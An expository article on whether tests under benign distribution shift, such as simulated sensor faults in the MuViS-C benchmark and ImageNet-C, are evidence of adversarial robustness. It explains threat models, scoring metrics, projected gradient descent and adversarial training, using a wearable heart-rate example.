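# Whether tests under benign distribution shift are evidence of adversarial robustness

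## Accidental failures and deliberate attacks

In machine learning, robustness is the degree to which a model keeps giving correct outputs when its inputs change. Inputs can change by accident, as when a lens fogs over, a sensor ages, or a hospital buys a new scanner. They can also change because someone chooses a change that will make the model fail. Engineering guidelines classify natural disturbances as safety hazards and the intentional exploitation of a weakness as a security hazard, according to *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2021). But much of the research literature had come to use "robustness" and "adversarial robustness" interchangeably, as Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) observe in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. Readers who see a model described as robust therefore have to ask what it is robust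 against, and whether evidence about accidents also applies to attacks.

### A heart rate from six channels

Virtual sensing uses the readings of other sensors to estimate a quantity that is hard to measure directly. In an example from *Reliable Virtual Sensing* (Brandt, Puetz and colleagues, 2026), a wrist device records blood volume pulse, skin conductance, temperature and acceleration over six channels. A neural network takes a window of 512 time steps, or 3,072 numbers, and estimates heart rate in beats per minute. An offset on the pulse channel alone is enough to make the estimate very inaccurate, even though the other five channels are still correct.

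Suppose the pulse sensor warms up and its readings drift upwards over the window. Nobody chose the amount, direction or timing of the drift. A simple range check may well miss the fault because, as Brandt and colleagues note, corrupted readings can mislead while staying within physically valid limits.

Suppose that an insurer pays the wearer for exercise, and that he wants the money without exercising. He has modified the device's software so that he can write any values to the pulse channel. He can try thousands of alterations to the signal on a copy of the model at home, keep the one that yields 140 beats per minute, and use it every evening. The alteration only has to be small enough to pass the insurer's checks, so it need not resemble drift or any other fault that a sensor has ever had.

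Both stories end with a wrong number caused by the same channel. They call for different measurements.

### Error sets, corruption robustness and adversarial robustness

Here, *x* is an input, *y* is the true value and *f*(*x*) is the model's output. The input distribution, *p*, gives the probability of each input in ordinary use, when the sensors are healthy. Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the data the model later receives. Mohseni and colleagues write this as p_S(x, y) ≠ p_T(x, y), with S for the training source and T for the test data. A common special case is covariate shift, in which the frequency of inputs changes but the relation between input and right answer does not; their examples include weather, lighting and the seasons. Sensor drift does not quite fit that special case because it also changes the relation between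 readings and true values. Readings that used to go with a heart rate of 70 may now come from a heart beating at 60.

A *benign distribution shift* is a change in the inputs that nobody chose in order to make the model fail. A *benign stress test* tests the model on inputs changed by such a shift, real or simulated.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, give definitions that cover both accidental failures and deliberate attacks. They start from the *error set*, E, which contains all the inputs on which the model is wrong. This definition applies directly to a classifier, but a heart-rate estimate is never exactly right, so it needs a tolerance. With a tolerance of 10 beats per minute, E contains every input for which |f(x) − y| > 10.

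The definition assumes, as Ford and colleagues state, that the right answer for an altered input is the right answer for the original. This is natural for the wearable, since a drifting sensor does not change the wearer's pulse. But drift can move one wearer's readings to values that another wearer produces with a healthy device. The same 3,072 numbers can then have different right answers for the two wearers, and a model that sees only the readings cannot be right about both.

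Let *q* be a distribution of corrupted inputs: ordinary windows with a random amount of drift added, for example. Let d(x, E) be the distance from an input to the nearest point of the error set, under some agreed measure of distance, and let ε be the largest change that the attacker may make. Then:

Corruption robustness = P(x ∉ E), for x drawn from q

Adversarial robustness = P(d(x, E) > ε), for x drawn from p

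Corruption robustness is the probability that the model is right on a randomly corrupted input, so it depends on how much of *q*'s probability falls in the error set E. Adversarial robustness is the share of clean inputs that have no error within distance ε. Even a single error within that distance makes the input count as a failure. An input that the model already gets wrong is at distance zero from E and also counts as a failure, so adversarial robustness can never exceed accuracy on clean data. A distance limit is the simplest way to specify which changes the attacker may make. More generally, a *threat model* specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge and permitted actions, and so determines the *perturbation set*, which contains every allowed change.

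An example with invented numbers shows how much corruption robustness and adversarial robustness can differ. Suppose the only possible change is a constant offset on the pulse channel, measured in standard deviations of that channel, and accidental offsets are spread evenly between −3 and 3. Model A errs whenever the offset is larger than 2.7 in either direction, which is a tenth of the range, so its corruption robustness is 90%. Model B errs only for offsets between 0.500 and 0.506, a thousandth of the range, so it scores 99.9%. An attacker who may add an offset of up to 1 cannot make model A err, but can make model B err every time by choosing 0.503. If all windows behave alike, the adversarial robustness of A is 100% and that of B is zero, the reverse of their order on the benign test. The definitions allow error sets as narrow as B's, but whether trained networks have them has to be measured.

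Hendrycks and Dietterich had made the same distinction slightly earlier, between average-case performance on corruptions and worst-case performance on small changes tailored to the classifier. Their formula for worst-case performance, min P(f(x + δ) = y), takes the minimum outside the probability, over all changes δ smaller than a budget *b*. Read literally, this describes an attacker who must find one change and apply it to every input. In Ford and colleagues' version, the attacker can choose a different change for each input, which makes him stronger and the resulting score the same or lower. This version fits the man on the sofa better, because he can look at tonight's readings before he alters them.

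The two quantities must also be estimated differently. Corruption robustness can be estimated by drawing inputs from *q* and counting how many the model gets right. With a thousand draws and a true value of 90%, the estimate has a standard error of about one percentage point. The same method fails for the worst case. A thousand random offsets would miss model B's error set more than a third of the time. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) gives a more extreme example, in which a system fails once in a billion random trials and a test with a million trials has just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. Such a system is excellent for most purposes, but an attacker who can work out where the failure lies can still exploit it.

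### Murphy's computer and Satan's computer

Computer security researchers distinguished accidental failures from deliberate attacks long before anyone applied the distinction to neural networks. In *Programming Satan's Computer* (1995), Anderson and Needham discuss cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges of messages by which machines establish each other's identity. These protocols are hard to get right even though they may consist of only two to five messages. A flaw in one well-known protocol went unnoticed for twelve years, and a flaw in another, which Needham co-invented, for seventeen. Anderson and Needham attribute the difficulty to an opponent who controls the network and can alter messages at will. They compare writing a protocol for such a network to programming Satan's computer, whose answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". Ordinary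 engineers, by contrast, program Murphy's computer, named after the law that whatever can go wrong will. Bruce Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, writes that a reliable program has to work despite random errors and mistakes, whereas a secure one has to work despite an intelligent adversary who repeatedly tries to make it fail in the worst way at the worst time.

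One of their cases is a bank fraud. A large British bank wanted its cash machines to work overnight while its mainframes were busy, so it wrote each customer's encrypted PIN on the magnetic strip of the card. The machine compared this with the PIN the customer typed, but nothing linked the encrypted PIN to the account number. A thief with a card encoder changed the account number on his own card to somebody else's, typed his own PIN and took the victim's money. He did not have to break the encryption. Scratched cards, worn strips or power cuts would probably not have revealed the flaw, since accidental damage hardly ever turns one valid account number into another.

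A natural reply is to demand that systems tolerate every possible fault, including malicious ones. In distributed computing, a Byzantine fault is one in which a machine may do anything, such as compute wrongly, give conflicting information to different parts of the system, or collude with other faulty machines. Geambasu, in a lecture course at Columbia University, lists software bugs, hardware failures and malicious attacks as possible causes. A system that tolerates Byzantine faults runs several copies of the same service, called replicas, and gives correct outputs as long as only a few of them are faulty. Such a system would seem, by definition, to resist attack as well.

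Schneider (2007), in a draft textbook on computer security, explains why this inference is hasty. The methods assume that replicas fail independently, which is reasonable for machines in separate places joined only by narrow communication channels. If a system of four replicas tolerates one fault, and each replica independently has a 1% chance of failing on a given day, the chance that two or more fail that day is about 0.06%. But an attack that compromises one replica will probably compromise the others if the attacker repeats it, so the 0.06% figure does not apply to attacks. Schneider adds that these methods aim almost exclusively at correct and timely outputs. They typically ignore confidentiality, which replication weakens because every extra copy of a secret gives an attacker another place to steal it from.

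Schneider's argument applies to the wearable with little change. A second pulse sensor on the other wrist is a good way to detect drift, because two sensors seldom drift in the same way in the same minute, so a disagreement between them reveals the fault. It does not protect against a wearer who writes the data on both channels. Schneider rejects the inference from "the permitted faults include malicious behaviour" to "the system resists malice" when the fault model leaves out the attacker's ability to make failures coincide.

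He also observes that natural events cause component failures at rates nobody controls, while attacks come from people with something to gain. This difference affects the distribution *q*. An engineer can record how often pulse sensors drift and by how much, and may expect similar drift next year. Attacks have no such fixed frequencies. If the insurer doubles the reward, more people will cheat, and if it publishes the offsets on which it tested the model, cheaters will try other offsets.

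The opposite inference, from resistance to attacks to resistance to accidents, is better supported. Carlini and colleagues argue that if a powerful adversary cannot make a system misbehave, this is strong evidence that unforeseen randomness will not either. Anderson and Needham hoped that lessons from programming "Satan's computer", which an adversary controls, would help with "Murphy's", which fails by accident. But if an attacker limited to offsets below 0.1 fails, that is little evidence of how the system will handle a sensor that drifts by 3, because the drift lies outside the perturbation set.

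### The parity bit

A parity bit is about the simplest device that protects against accidents but not attacks. To send the four bits 1001, the sender adds a fifth, chosen so that the number of ones is even. Since 1001 already has two ones, the extra bit is 0 and the message is 10010. The receiver counts the ones and rejects the message if the count is odd. If noise flips the second bit, the receiver gets 11010, which has three ones, and rejects it. Flipping any one bit changes the count by one, so the check catches every single-bit error.

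Flipping both the second and last bits changes the message to 11011. It has four ones, an even number, so the receiver accepts it and reads 1101 where the sender wrote 1001.

Random noise seldom produces an altered message that passes the parity check. If each bit flips independently with a probability of one in a thousand, about one message in two hundred is damaged, and the check catches 99.8% of those. If the error set is the altered messages that the receiver accepts, and *q* is the distribution of messages after noise, corruption robustness is about 99.999%. The nearest error to every valid message is exactly two bit flips away, so adversarial robustness is 100% against an attacker who can flip one bit and zero against an attacker who can flip two. No amount of testing with noise would change either kind of robustness, and less noisy cables would raise only corruption robustness.

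Anyone who changes a message can also recompute its parity bit, so security engineers use a checksum that depends on a secret key. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines this *message authentication code (MAC)* as a checksum that uses a key "to detect both accidental and intentional modifications of data". An attacker without the key cannot feasibly recompute the code after changing the message.

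Designers have confused the two kinds of checksum in products that millions of people used. In *Intercepting Mobile Communications*, Borisov, Goldberg and Wagner described practical attacks on WEP, the protocol meant to keep early wireless networks private, and traced its flaws to misapplied cryptographic building blocks. WEP checked the integrity of each packet with CRC-32, a more elaborate relative of the parity bit that is good at detecting random errors. CRC-32 uses no key and is linear, which means that the checksum of a message combined with a change equals the checksum of the message combined with the checksum of the change. An attacker could therefore choose which bits to flip, work out which checksum bits had to flip with them, and alter an encrypted packet without reading it. WEP's encryption did not prevent this, because flipping a bit in the encrypted packet flips the same bit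 in the decrypted packet.

### Two questions

Whether benign tests are evidence about attacks is really two questions, and they need not have matching answers.

If random drift makes the heart-rate model err in a benign test, somebody could make the same change on purpose. But the threat model may not permit that change, because the drift in the test may be far larger than anything the insurer's checks would let through. In that case, the failure is evidence of vulnerability to attacks within the threat model only if there is some reason to think that errors far from a clean input indicate errors close to it.

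A parity bit can score 99.999% on a benign test and still give no protection against an attacker who flips two chosen bits. But its error set follows from a known rule, and its nearest errors are always two flips away, whereas nobody designed the error set of a trained network. If such sets tend to have simple shapes, the share of noisy inputs that fall into them may give some information about how close the sets come to clean inputs.

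## How tests of sensor faults and other benign shifts are scored

Benign stress tests need damaged inputs, and real ones are scarce. Balaban, Saxena and colleagues note in *Modeling, Detection, and Disambiguation of Sensor Faults for Aerospace Applications* that few sensor faults have been recorded and that engineers find it hard to produce a particular fault on purpose. Testers therefore usually write formulas for the faults and apply them to clean recordings.

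Balaban and colleagues traced the physical causes of failure in eight kinds of sensor and sorted the results into five behaviours: bias (a constant offset), drift (an offset that changes over time), scaling, noise, and the hard fault, in which the output sticks at one value. Platinum thermometers, for instance, can drift by several degrees a year at high temperatures. Other engineers divide the faults differently. Ni and colleagues distinguish eight types, according to *Generic Sensor Failure Modeling for Cooperative Systems*. *A Survey on Data Quality for Dependable Monitoring in Wireless Sensor Networks* (Jesus, Casimiro and Oliveira, 2017) lists six, including occasional outliers and "trimming", where a sensor distorts values outside a certain range. The survey treats malicious changes to the data separately from these faults, under "trustworthiness", and suggests cryptographic signatures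 against them.

### Ten faults at twenty severities

MuViS-C, the benchmark behind the heart-rate example, draws on these lists. Brandt and colleagues assembled nine datasets from six fields: two on air pollution in Beijing, three recordings of race cars, and one each on heart rate, battery charge, tyre temperature and a simulated chemical plant. They trained six types of model on each dataset, plus three variants of one type with extra training for robustness.

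The test first rescales every channel to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It then applies a fault to one channel and leaves the others unchanged. The fault's strength depends on a severity *s*, which runs from 0.05 to 1 in 20 equal steps, and on a constant *k*. The constant is set to 3 because a common rule of thumb treats readings more than three standard deviations from the mean as anomalous. A bias fault adds *s* × *k* to every reading, so at severity 0.5 it shifts the channel by 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 standard deviations.

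The table gives the effect of each fault at severity 0.5. The last column shows the error under that fault as a multiple of the error on clean data, averaged over all severities, channels, datasets and models.

| Fault | Effect at severity 0.5 (in standard deviations) | Error relative to clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Trimming, soft | The part of a reading beyond ±1.5 shrinks to 40% | 1.07 |
| Trimming, hard | Readings stop at ±1.5 | 1.13 |
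| Outliers | About 15% of readings get a random spike of up to ±3 | 1.19 |
| Time-varying scaling | Readings grow by a factor that rises from 1 to 2 | 1.29 |
| Non-linear drift | An offset rises from 0 to 1.5, slowly at first | 1.45 |
| Scaling | Readings double | 1.46 |
| Noise | Each reading gets a random error of typical size 1.5 | 1.55 |
| Linear drift | An offset rises steadily from 0 to 1.5 | 1.55 |
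| Bias | Every reading rises by 1.5 | 1.81 |
| Hard fault | Every reading equals 1.5 | 1.92 |

The heart-rate data have six channels, which gives 10 × 6 × 20 = 1,200 settings. Each model has to process the whole test set of 12,940 windows in each setting.

Some of the formulas are narrower than the faults they represent. The bias and drift formulas only raise readings, and the scaling formula only enlarges them, although Balaban and colleagues describe piezoelectric crystals that come loose and give a weaker signal. Severity also means different things for different faults. At a severity of 0.05, a bias shifts readings by only 0.15 standard deviations, but a sensor with a hard fault loses its signal completely, because severity changes only the value at which it sticks.

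Scaling is also unrealistic because it is applied to the rescaled data, where an average reading is zero and so stays unchanged. Suppose skin temperature averages 33 °C with a standard deviation of 1 °C. A real sensor that reads 10% too high would report 33 °C as 36.3 °C, a shift of 3.3 standard deviations, which is more than the largest bias in the benchmark.

### Average error, relative error and first failure

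The basic measurement in each setting is the root-mean-square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error, which gives large misses extra weight. Brandt and colleagues combine these errors into three scores:

mPC = the average RMSE over all settings

rPC = mPC ÷ RMSE on clean data

s_cross = the lowest severity at which the RMSE in any setting is at least as large as that of always guessing the training-set average

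The abbreviations stand for mean and relative performance under corruption. They come from *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues, 2019), where they measure performance and higher is better, but in MuViS-C they measure error, so lower is better. For s_cross, higher is better, and a model that never reaches the threshold gets the best score.

One of the six model types, TST, is a transformer, the kind of neural network that also underlies current language models. On clean heart-rate data its RMSE is 6.9 beats per minute. Its mPC is 12.5, so its rPC is 12.5 ÷ 6.9, or about 1.8. The published ratios imply that always guessing the average gives an error of about 23 beats per minute, and TST's error first reaches that level at severity 0.5.

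In terms of the earlier definitions, mPC is an average over a distribution *q* in which every fault, channel and severity is equally likely. Unlike corruption robustness, it depends on the size of the errors.

Brandt and colleagues present s_cross as a measure of worst-case fragility, but it is a minimum over only the faults they listed in advance. The bias faults shift a channel by 0.15, 0.30, 0.45, 0.60 and so on, so Model B from the earlier example, with its narrow band of errors just above 0.5, would pass all of them. The man with the modified wearable could still make it fail. He can also set each of the 512 pulse readings separately, instead of choosing among ten formulas, and he can alter several channels together. Even if he kept to the listed faults and changed just two channels, he would have 15 pairs of channels and 200 faults for each channel, or 600,000 combinations.

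Each RMSE in this minimum is calculated over the whole test set, with the same fault setting applied to every window, so a fault that causes large errors in only a few windows may never reach the threshold. An attacker can choose a different alteration for each window. An error far below the threshold may also be enough for the attacker, since a model that is wrong by 15 beats per minute on average still counts as better than guessing.

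### Adversarial training against sensor faults

One of the three robust variants of TST used adversarial training, in which an attack alters some of the training inputs while the model learns. Brandt and colleagues considered limiting these alterations to between 0.05 and 0.3 standard deviations, far below the 3 standard deviations of the strongest bias. They tuned the limit and the other settings for low clean error and stability under a few simulated sensor faults, so even the adversarial training was adjusted to do well on a benign test.

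It lowered the geometric mean of rPC over the nine datasets from 1.716 to 1.253, the lowest and therefore best value of the nine models in the study. But the geometric mean of its clean error, measured relative to the best model on each dataset, rose from 1.329 to 1.764.

Clean error is the denominator of rPC, so a model can improve its rPC by getting worse on clean data. Most of the gain here comes from higher clean error. On the same kind of normalised scale, average error under faults fell by about 3%, from 1.476 to 1.430, while clean error rose by about 33%.

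Individual datasets differ a good deal, as these three show. Errors are in the units of the quantity that the model estimates.

| Dataset | Training | Clean error | mPC | rPC | s_cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | Ordinary | 6.89 | 12.52 | 1.817 | 0.50 |
| | Adversarial | 13.07 | 15.36 | 1.175 | 0.45 |
| Tyre temperature | Ordinary | 3.79 | 8.17 | 2.157 | 0.05 |
| | Adversarial | 3.46 | 4.57 | 1.324 | 0.05 |
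| Air quality (PM10) | Ordinary | 97.34 | 106.23 | 1.091 | 0.25 |
| | Adversarial | 94.72 | 101.39 | 1.070 | 0.05 |

On tyre temperature, the gain is real because adversarial training nearly halved error under faults and slightly reduced clean error. On heart rate, the adversarially trained model has a much better rPC than the ordinary model, but its errors with healthy sensors are larger than the ordinary model's average error with a faulty sensor. The ordinary model is therefore the better choice for measuring a wearer's pulse.

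For PM10, the concentration of particles up to 10 micrometres across, every average improved, but the severity of first failure dropped from 0.25 to 0.05, the lowest value on the grid. The published scores do not show which fault was responsible. A stuck sensor is plausible, because it is the only fault that removes the whole signal at that severity. In a separate test that replaced one channel at a time with its average, the adversarially trained model also did worse than the ordinary one on PM10, with a mean error of 113 compared with 108.

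One dataset is weak evidence for a general trade-off. Across all nine datasets, adversarial training raised s_cross on five, lowered it on three and left it unchanged on one. The differences in s_cross among the nine models were not statistically significant (p = 0.187). PM10 does show that a better average can coincide with an earlier first failure, even within a fixed list of benign faults.

Brandt and colleagues use the attack only to produce training data. They report no attack on the finished models in the main text or appendices, so their results do not show whether the adversarially trained TST resists an attacker any better than the ordinary one.

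A model could also get a low rPC without adversarial training. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, reached 1.281 with no special training and had the best average rank on mPC. The ranking of ModernTCN, a convolutional network, depended on the score and the dataset. It was the most accurate model on clean data but had the worst rPC, at 2.112. Its average error under faults was the lowest of all nine models on heart rate, at 5.3 beats per minute, but the highest on tyre temperature.

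### ImageNet-C

Testing with a fixed list of faults at graded severities comes from computer vision. Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C from the validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They applied 15 corruptions in four groups (noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts such as JPEG compression) at five severities each, which gives 75 altered versions of every image. Their protocol discourages training on the test corruptions because the aim is to measure how well a model performs on corruptions absent from its training data.

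Some corruptions are harder than others, so they divide a model's errors by those of AlexNet, an older network. For a corruption *c*, with E for the error rate at each severity:

CE(c) = (sum of the model's E over five severities) ÷ (sum of AlexNet's E over the same five)

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 values, written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and ResNet-50, a later and more accurate network, scores 76.7. Part of that improvement comes from better accuracy on clean images, where ResNet-50's error rate is 23.9% and AlexNet's is 43.5%. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore define a relative mCE, which subtracts each model's clean error before the division. They found negligible progress from AlexNet to the ResNet family on that measure.

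Brandt and colleagues compare rPC to this relative score, but subtracting errors and dividing them can rank models differently. Suppose one model's error rises from 10% to 20% under fog and another's from 40% to 60%. The first model has the smaller increase (10 points against 20) but the larger ratio (2 against 1.5).

ImageNet-C has also become less informative. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that the huge image collections scraped from the web already contain noise, blur and compression artefacts. A model trained on them has probably seen most of the test's corruptions, so a high score may reflect familiarity more than an ability to handle new damage. As a replacement, they designed six artificial distortions, such as a mosaic that rebuilds each photograph out of small unrelated pictures. Across the 58 vision models they tested, scores had levelled off on a 16-class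 version of ImageNet-C but varied widely on the new set, where the best models matched or beat the best human observers.

### Photographs that nobody altered

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested whether robustness to synthetic changes, such as fog generated by a formula, carries over to natural variation in photographs. They ran 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions. The natural test sets included ImageNetV2, which was built by repeating ImageNet's original collection procedure, and ObjectNet, which shows objects in varied scenes.

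They argue that accuracy on the new photographs alone is a poor measure of robustness. In their example, model *a* gets 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted one, while model *b* gets 90% and 76%. Model *b* is slightly more accurate on the shifted test, but its accuracy drops by 14 points, compared with 5 for model *a*.

Simply comparing the losses would not be quite fair either, because the usual loss may depend on where a model starts. Taori and colleagues therefore fitted a curve, β, through the results of 78 standard models, which predicts shifted accuracy from standard accuracy. *Effective robustness* is the distance of a model from that curve:

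ρ = accuracy on the shifted test − β(accuracy on the standard test)

Suppose the curve predicts 70% accuracy under the shift for model *a*, which has 80% standard accuracy, and 82% for model *b*, which has 90%. Model *a* then has an effective robustness of +5 points and model *b* of −6.

On ImageNetV2, the curve predicted the results of standard models almost perfectly, and most techniques meant to increase robustness did not raise models above it. Training on larger and more varied data was the main exception, but the gains were small. For example, a network trained on 11,000 classes of images had an effective robustness of 2.1 points. Taori and colleagues found that robustness to synthetic changes was at most a weak predictor of robustness to natural ones, so success on simulated benign shifts is uncertain evidence even about real ones.

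Effective robustness has the same weakness as rPC: a model can score higher even though it loses accuracy on both the original and the shifted data. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in a model's accuracy on shifted data when a technique is applied to it. They needed this second score for tests built from video, which score each model on its worst frame among near-identical neighbours. On one such test, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but adversarial training lowered accuracy on the worst frames by an average of 8.5 points.

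Their collection also includes a borderline case, ImageNet-A, which contains only photographs that a particular ResNet-50 had misclassified. The images are unaltered, but they were selected for making a model fail, so the shift is not benign in the sense used here. It is also a weak attack on any other model, because the images were chosen before that model was tested. Models more accurate than ResNet-50 improved sharply on it.

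### Choices behind the scores

The list of faults matters most when researchers use it to design defences as well as to test them. In *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) measured how much training on one corruption helps with another. The noises and blurs in ImageNet-C overlapped heavily, so the average score counts much the same ability several times. They looked for corruptions that overlapped with none of the benchmark's 15 and found two: a plain border around the image and a plain square covering part of it. Three of four models known for good results on ImageNet-C did worse on both than a standard ResNet-50. Training one of the three on specially generated noise had lowered its corruption error from 81 to 60 on the noises, blurs and pixelation, but raised it from 63 to 71 on the square.

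Benchmarks with more varied corruptions are somewhat better at predicting robustness to natural shifts. In *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021), the same three researchers sorted 40 corruptions into six categories and built thousands of small benchmarks from them. The average correlation with robustness on ObjectNet was 0.695 for benchmarks with six corruptions from two categories, and 0.757 for those with one corruption from each of the six categories. MuViS-C may well have some of the imbalance they describe, since its ten faults include two kinds each of drift, scaling and trimming.

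Training for one fault can also leave a related one unsolved. *Blackout vs. Freeze* (2026) describes a robot-control model trained with black frames in place of some camera images. This training raised task success from 2.7% to 53% when the scene camera froze instead of going black, but only from zero to 30% when the wrist camera froze. A test that used only black frames would have missed the remaining failures.

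Even accidental faults can affect several channels at once. *Self-Supervised Mask-Aware Transformers for Fault-Tolerant FBG Force Sensing* (2026) describes a force sensor for surgical robots in which eight channels share four optical fibres, so a single fracture disables two channels. Brandt and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark is limited because it tests only single-channel faults and uses a fixed value of *k*. They have not yet tested whether another value would change the ranking of the models. Li and colleagues set their scale differently, by raising the severity until either people or a chosen model did no better than chance, so "severity 1" has no common meaning across benchmarks.

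The last choice is how to combine the results. Windmann, Boschmann and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Robustness*, test forecasting models on industrial sensor data and give each model a score for every fault, where 1 means no harm and 0 means collapse. They multiply these scores. An average, they argue, can dilute a complete failure on one fault, and a minimum ignores gradual losses on all the others. Three invented models, each tested on ten faults, show how much depends on this:

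| Scores on the ten faults | Average | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model P: 0.9 on nine, 0.1 on one | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.039 |
| Model Q: 0.75 on all | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.056 |
| Model R: 0.6 on all | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.006 |

P ranks first by the average, last by the minimum, and second by the product. Averaging over datasets raises the same problem. Three of the nine datasets in MuViS-C are race-car recordings, so motorsport makes up a third of every overall figure.

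An engineer who knows which sensors fail in a given machine will find the results for single faults more useful than any total, because he can weight them by his own maintenance records and choose a model accordingly. He can also test a repair. Brandt and colleagues trained one of the three robust variants of TST with channels randomly switched off. Over the full list of faults, its average error was higher than that of ordinary TST. But when they replaced a failed channel with that channel's average value, as an operator could after an alarm, the variant's error was only 3.4% higher than on clean data, compared with 72% higher for ordinary TST. That result is valuable for a factory with a reliable fault detector. The repair would help against the man with the modified wearable only if the detector also noticed signals that he had chosen to look normal.

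## How robustness to an attacker is defined and tested

Someone who modifies a wearable to mislead an insurer's heart-rate model needs only one alteration that works on that night's readings, whatever the model's average error. To test the model against this attacker, the insurer must first state what he wants, what he knows and what he can change. A list of sensor faults does not specify these things. Zhao (2026) notes in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, that a robustness guarantee may require a threat model that natural distribution shift does not imply.

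### A threat model for the wearable

The insurer's threat model might read:

- Goal: an estimate of at least 140 beats per minute while the wearer's heart beats at 65.
- Knowledge: the whole model, including its weights, and the insurer's checks.
- Permitted actions: a change of up to 0.3 standard deviations to each of the 512 pulse readings in a window, and no change to the other five channels.

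The limit of 0.3 is based on the simplifying assumption that the insurer's checks let through every smaller change and catch every larger one. It is also the largest value that Brandt and colleagues considered for their adversarial training.

The attacker's goal matters because an attacker may want only certain errors. A malware author wants a detector to pass a malicious program as harmless and gains nothing if it flags a harmless one. With the earlier tolerance of 10 beats per minute, the heart-rate model fails the general test if its estimate is off by 11, but the man needs it to be off by 75. The model could therefore fail that test without costing the insurer any money.

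Carlini and colleagues advise defenders to assume that the attacker knows exactly how the defence works, which is known in cryptography as Kerckhoffs' principle. Tests that make this assumption are called white-box tests. A model that withstands a fully informed attacker also withstands a less informed one, but the reverse does not hold. The defender may keep a small secret, such as an encryption key, if it is easy to replace and attackers can't extract it by using the system. A fixed random number added to every output would fail the second condition, because an attacker who knows what the model would output without it can find the number by subtraction. Full knowledge is a realistic assumption for the wearable, because the man owns the device that runs the model.

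The permitted actions define the perturbation set:

Δ = {δ : |δᵢ| ≤ 0.3 for the 512 pulse readings, δᵢ = 0 for the other 2,560 numbers}

This set limits the largest change to any single number, which is the ℓ∞ norm of the change. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so limiting it lets the attacker change one number more if he changes the others less. With an ℓ2 limit of 1, he can change one reading by 1 or all 512 by 0.044 each. The ℓ0 norm counts how many numbers change, regardless of how much. A norm ball is the set of all changes whose norm is within the limit.

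A precise threat model also makes it possible to refute a defender's claim. If the insurer claims robustness up to 0.3, fooling the model with a change of 2 doesn't refute that claim, though it shows that the claim may be of limited use.

### Projected gradient descent

A loss function, L, gives a number for how wrong an output is, such as the squared error. Carlini and colleagues write the worst-case loss in essentially this form:

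worst-case loss = average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in Δ of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

The formula takes the largest loss that a permitted change can cause for each input and averages these losses over the inputs. If L is 1 for an error and 0 for a right answer, the result is one minus adversarial robustness. Much of the literature calls adversarial robustness "robust accuracy".

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021), the paper behind a public ranking of defended image classifiers, notes that computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard for norm balls, even for single-layer networks. In practice, exact methods do not scale to large networks, so testers instead search for input changes that cause errors.

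The standard search is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It relies on the gradient, which contains one number for each input value and gives the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases. Backpropagation, the procedure that also trains the network, computes all of these rates in one go. The search then runs as follows:

1. Start at a random point of the perturbation set around the clean input.
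2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move each value that the attacker may change by a small fixed step, up if its gradient is positive and down if it is negative.
4. Project the result back into the set by moving any value outside its permitted range to the nearest value inside it.
5. Repeat from step 2.

In symbols, with α for the step size, steps 2 to 4 are

x(t+1) = project[ x(t) + α · sign(gradient of L at x(t)) ]

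*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2020) describes 20 rounds of this update, mostly with a step of 0.15 times the limit, but without the random start. For the wearable, the step would be 0.15 × 0.3 = 0.045. If a pulse reading has a clean value of 1.20, the attacker may set it anywhere from 0.90 to 1.50. If the random start puts it at 1.28 and its gradient stays positive, four steps raise it to 1.46. The fifth would raise it to 1.505, so the projection returns it to 1.50.

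The method changes all 512 readings at once, each in its most harmful direction. Because the man wants a high estimate, he can use the estimate itself in place of the loss. If changing a single reading by one standard deviation moved the estimate by only half a beat per minute, changing all 512 by 0.3 standard deviations in the chosen directions would move it by 512 × 0.3 × 0.5, or about 77 beats per minute, enough to raise it from 65 to 142.

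This sum assumes that every reading has a constant effect. In a real network the effects vary from point to point, so PGD recomputes the gradient after every small step. The search can still get stuck at a local peak, where no small step raises the loss even though a much larger loss exists elsewhere in the set. Testers can repeat the search from several random starts and keep the worst result, but this doesn't guarantee that they have found the maximum.

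### Training against the attack

Adversarial training puts this search inside the training loop. With θ for the network's weights, the aim is

min over θ of { average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in Δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ] }

In each round, the trainer takes a batch of examples, runs PGD against the current weights, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered inputs. The next round needs fresh attacks because the weights have changed. An attack step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so training with ten-step attacks takes roughly eleven times as much as training without them.

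Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) explain in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* that adversarial training minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss, because PGD may miss the worst change. Certified training instead minimises an upper bound. Interval bound propagation is a simple way to get this bound. It takes the permitted range of every input value and calculates, layer by layer, a range that must contain every possible output.

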